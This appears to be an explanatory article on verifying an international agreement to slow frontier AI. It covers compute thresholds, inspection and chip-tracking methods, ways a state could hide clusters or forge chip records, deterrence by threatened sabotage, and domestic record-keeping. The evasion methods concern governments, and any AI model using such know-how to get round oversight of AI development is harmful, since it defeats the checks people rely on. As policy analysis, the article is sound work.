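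The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that a limit on compute alone would fail as researchers learned to do more with less compute. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue, although an advance in training a driving system might also help to train a chatbot.

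A country that suspected a violation would first use a dispute procedure. If that failed, members could apply diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and finally act to disrupt the project. The text does not specify the means of disruption, but they would presumably include cyberattacks and perhaps force.

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the agreement they propose. They also acknowledge that it would give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think racing is worse. People who think extinction is much less likely will find these sacrifices harder to justify, and might prefer higher limits or a shorter agreement.

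They largely agree with critics of domestic rules about the limits of one country acting alone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

### How inspectors could detect cheating

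Researchers have proposed checking an AI agreement in several ways at once, so that a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat without being caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, some built into chips, some attached to them and some relying on people. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers warned in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that some of the methods are less mature than others. The field is small (MIRI, for example, is also among the institutions behind *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025)), so agreement between such reports is weaker evidence than it may seem.

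The simplest check is to count chips. Nvidia and TSMC know how many they have made, and inspectors could compare those totals with each country's register. A missing batch might point to a secret data centre. A government could cheat by not declaring chips smuggled in earlier, or by understating what its own factories produced. The margin of error is already large, since the middle estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is nearly five times the number needed for one training run of 10^26 operations.

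Governments can also look for data centers, using satellites to spot construction, cooling equipment and waste heat, and electricity records to identify large new customers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cheating state could hide its chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power, or divide them among many small sites, though training across distant sites is slower and harder.

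On-site inspectors can check serial numbers and confirm that a building declared as a warehouse is not full of servers. Countries have plenty of experience with monitoring under other treaties. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, which cut American and former Soviet nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. But inspectors see only what is there when they arrive. The MIRI draft suggests keeping clusters within 12 hours' travel of an international airport, which would leave a country less time to move equipment or change what it was doing.

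Once inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out what the chips are used for. Training a model usually requires much more communication between chips than answering users' questions does. Sensors on the power supply and network cables could detect the difference, or inspectors could install slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. Relying on this difference may become less effective, because developers are looking for ways to train with less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model also spends much of its training producing answers, which can look like ordinary use from outside.

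A chip with suitable security features could also sign a record of its location and the work it had done, or be designed not to run without a valid licence. An owner with a laboratory and plenty of time might break into the chip and forge the record, and most existing chips lack strong protections. Buyers may also fear that their chips could be switched off from abroad. In July 2025, after members of Congress had proposed tracking exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20.

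Inspectors can learn more by checking the work itself. The data centre's operator declares every job and saves copies of the model as training proceeds. Inspectors choose some segments of training between saved copies at random, run them again and see whether they get the declared result. If the operator has lied about 5 percent of the segments, re-running 60 randomly chosen segments has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of exposing at least one lie. If there are 10,000 segments, this repeats only 0.6 percent of the work. But the method cannot detect work on undeclared chips, and re-running honestly declared work may give slightly different results because chips can do the arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding.

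Finally, governments may detect a secret project through the people who work on it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could notice if many of the best ones vanished from public life. A whistleblower can reveal a project that no satellite would find, but a state can keep the team small and threaten its members' families. The Soviet Union used that kind of secrecy to hide its biological weapons programme for years.

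Most of these methods expose something that a government or company would rather keep to itself:

| Method | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Customers and military stocks | Sales records exist, but nobody has a full count of older and smuggled chips |
| Finding data centres | Few at the site, but perhaps the observer's own abilities | In use for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Building layout, security and military work | Proven in other treaties, but inspectors need a right of access |
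| Power and network sensors | Type and timing of work | The parts exist, but need testing against a determined cheat |
| Checks built into chips | Location and use | Weaker versions in months, strong ones in two to five years |
| Re-running work | Code, training data and weights | Needs secure facilities that both sides trust |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Identities of sources | In use, but unpredictable |

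The times for chips come from a 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite. They knew of no significant progress since then, so they would count the times from 2025.

Using several detection methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose six methods each have a 30 percent chance of detecting a secret project. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 percent. But if the project avoids all six by using chips that nobody knows about, they may be little better than one. More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the six wrongly flags 2 percent of honest facilities a year, inspectors watching 500 facilities would have to investigate about 57.

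### A fixed threshold against better algorithms

Most of these checks work best against large clusters, but the cluster needed for a given capability is shrinking. An H100 running at 40 percent utilisation for 100 days performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time needs about 29,000 H100s.

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The number of H100s needed to match today's 10^26-operation model in 100 days would fall like this:

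| Time from now | Efficiency rises sixfold a year | Efficiency rises threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| One year | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| Two years | 800 | 3,300 |
| Three years | 135 | 1,100 |

At the faster rate, it would take about seven months for the cluster to drop below 10,000 chips, the size that intelligence agencies could probably find. After two years it would use roughly a megawatt of electricity, no more than a large office building. Newer chips would reduce the number of chips further, since one B200 does the work of more than two H100s.

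The same calculation applies to the MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, using faster 8-bit arithmetic, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in four months after one year, and in three weeks after two. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as compute.

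The sixfold rate may not continue under a treaty. Researchers test new algorithms on large numbers of chips, so limits on compute should slow their discoveries. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements also work best at large scale. In his hypothetical example, a new model design increases efficiency by 10 percent in a tiny training run but fourfold in a run of 10^25 operations. A secret project with a few hundred chips might therefore gain less from new algorithms than the table suggests. However, AI systems now do much of the research, which could make progress faster than the historical average.

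In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A treaty that limited only runs above 10^26 would not have restricted any of these models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic now recommends 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors', which makes the recommendation more credible.

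backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The post singled out Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances and monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs fewer chips than Plan A assumed, publishing the advances would help secret projects sooner. Another user replied that "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest to have used more, and guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. That is only a guess, and even if it is right, one year of sixfold progress would bring the same capability below 10^26.

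### What could replace a fixed compute limit

Negotiators could lower the limit every year. To keep pace with sixfold annual progress, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The MIRI draft lets its technical body make urgent changes for 30 days, after which the executive council must approve them. But as the limit falls, it covers more companies and eventually universities, and inspectors must find smaller clusters.

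Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on capabilities, which would address the danger more directly, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. By the time a test shows that a model is too capable, its developer already has it and someone could steal it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain average loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limit would still apply if a more efficient algorithm reached that loss with less compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

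Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stop at the permitted loss and then keep making its model more capable. Countries would also need a secret set of test texts and a way to test each other's unreleased models on it.

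Another approach limits how companies divide their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, recording the chip-hours, the user and the model involved. Auditors would check the logs, and a cap would then limit the share of compute used to make models more capable. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for this work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

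A simple model gives some idea of how much the cap would slow research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, with AI workers counted as labour. If research compute fell from 64 to 15 percent of the total and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52 percent, of its former speed. Labour would have to become 3.3 times as productive to cancel the effect. Better AI researchers might achieve that within a few years, and a company that doubled its chips every year would regain its old amount of research compute in just over two years.

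Companies would also have an incentive to describe capabilities research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Larger problems arise between countries. A cap that allowed every company the same percentage would preserve the American advantage in chips, while a cap on the absolute amount would remove it.

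### Why a state would join, and what would keep it there

The MIRI draft offers members access to AI chips, which they could own and make under supervision. By default, members would not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If that did not persuade enough countries to join, members could also stop renting computing power to non-members or selling them access to models. A country with no frontier developer would give up little by joining and would risk losing access to all of these if it stayed out. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so some governments might also gain votes by joining.

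China and the United States are harder to persuade. Under the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, the United States could not use its larger supply of chips to train stronger models, though it could still run more copies of existing ones. This should make the agreement more attractive to China than Amodei's plan to preserve the American lead, and less attractive to the United States. Salib thinks China would reject any deal that left it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual agreement. China could throttle trade in return, and a government that joined under pressure would have more reason to cheat.

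A member might also join, build up its chip industry and then leave. The draft therefore makes chipmaking equipment harder to transfer than chips, which last only a few years, and lets the council cap total production. Other countries could also quickly disable chips that are kept in known places. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with existing chips might still build a dangerous system before anyone could stop it. Destroying all the chips would give the others much more warning, but would also end AI's useful work.

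Taiwan needs a special arrangement, because it makes most of the best chips and China would object to its joining the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement might work for inspecting chip factories.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

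Some strategists think rivals can restrain each other without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No country makes a bid for AI dominance, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They argue that the conditions for this standoff already exist, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

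Deterrence would change the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a country scores 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. Suppose successful sabotage reduces the score for racing alone to 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, the expected score for racing alone is 4 − 3*q*, so restraint is better when *q* is above one third. But the rival has to detect the project, decide to attack and succeed. If the chances of these steps are 60, 60 and 80 percent, *q* is only about 29 percent, and racing still has the higher expected score.

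*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that countries cannot see each other's progress well enough to rely on threats of sabotage, and could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state responds to an explosion that everyone can see, whereas a state sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act on a prediction about what the rival is about to build.

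Even if sabotage destroys a building, it may delay an AI project by months rather than end it, because developers keep backups of their weights. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. An AI project continued in secret after an attack could also use the smaller clusters that better algorithms make possible. An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a war between nuclear powers.

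Defenders of deterrence can reply that it has never required perfect information, and that fear of an attack may be enough to make a government hold back. Deterrence also works without a rival's signature, which is an advantage while no treaty is in prospect. But it depends on much of the same knowledge as a treaty, and countries would have to get that knowledge by spying instead of inspection. The MIRI draft allows disruption only as a last resort, after a dispute procedure that would give an accused country the chance to admit inspectors.

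### Domestic records for an international inspector

A treaty binds governments, but most frontier developers are private companies, so each government would need domestic law to carry it out. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote rules for American companies. With AI, countries could pass some of these laws first. Existing rules already cover part of what inspectors would need:

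| What inspectors would need | Closest existing rule or practice | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | American export licences and shipment reports | Chips sold within the United States and chips made in China |
| Which large training runs are planned | Notification to the European Commission at 10^25 operations | Developers with no European business |
| How companies use their compute | Voluntary disclosures | Common definitions and compulsory audits |
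| Serious incidents | Reports under SB 53 and the EU AI Act | A duty to share them with other governments |
| Warnings from staff | Whistleblower protection in SB 53 | Protection for people who contact a foreign inspector |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows what more complete reports might contain. The company published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures. A law could require the same figures from every large developer, so that no company would have to disclose useful information while its competitors withheld theirs.

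The quality of these records would determine what auditors could detect under a treaty. A company with 50,000 H100s has about 438 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million of them, or 16 percent. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit errors to about 6 percent, or 26 million chip-hours, so the run would be too large to hide within the error. After one year of sixfold progress, training an equally capable model would take under 12 million chip-hours and could be hidden. Auditors would then need more precise logs or a second method, such as re-running samples of the work.

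Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust records that only the other's officials had checked. But foreign inspectors could compare a company's logs with its electricity bills and the chipmakers' sales records. Several years of records are harder to forge than a single declaration, especially if they date from before anyone expected a treaty. The records would also attract spies, since they would reveal where the best models are and what the company is working on.

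Unlike reports, licensing would give a government the legal power to stop a training run. A government would need that power to keep a promise that every developer will stay below a limit. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has an AI law that requires permission to train a model, although in June the American government used export law to take two finished models off the market.

Unilateral limits could weaken a country's position in negotiations, because it would have less to offer in exchange for limits on other countries. Record-keeping requirements avoid this problem because companies can log their chips and training runs without slowing down. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to register their chip clusters, and a government that already required registration could meet that deadline from its own records instead of having to find the chips first.
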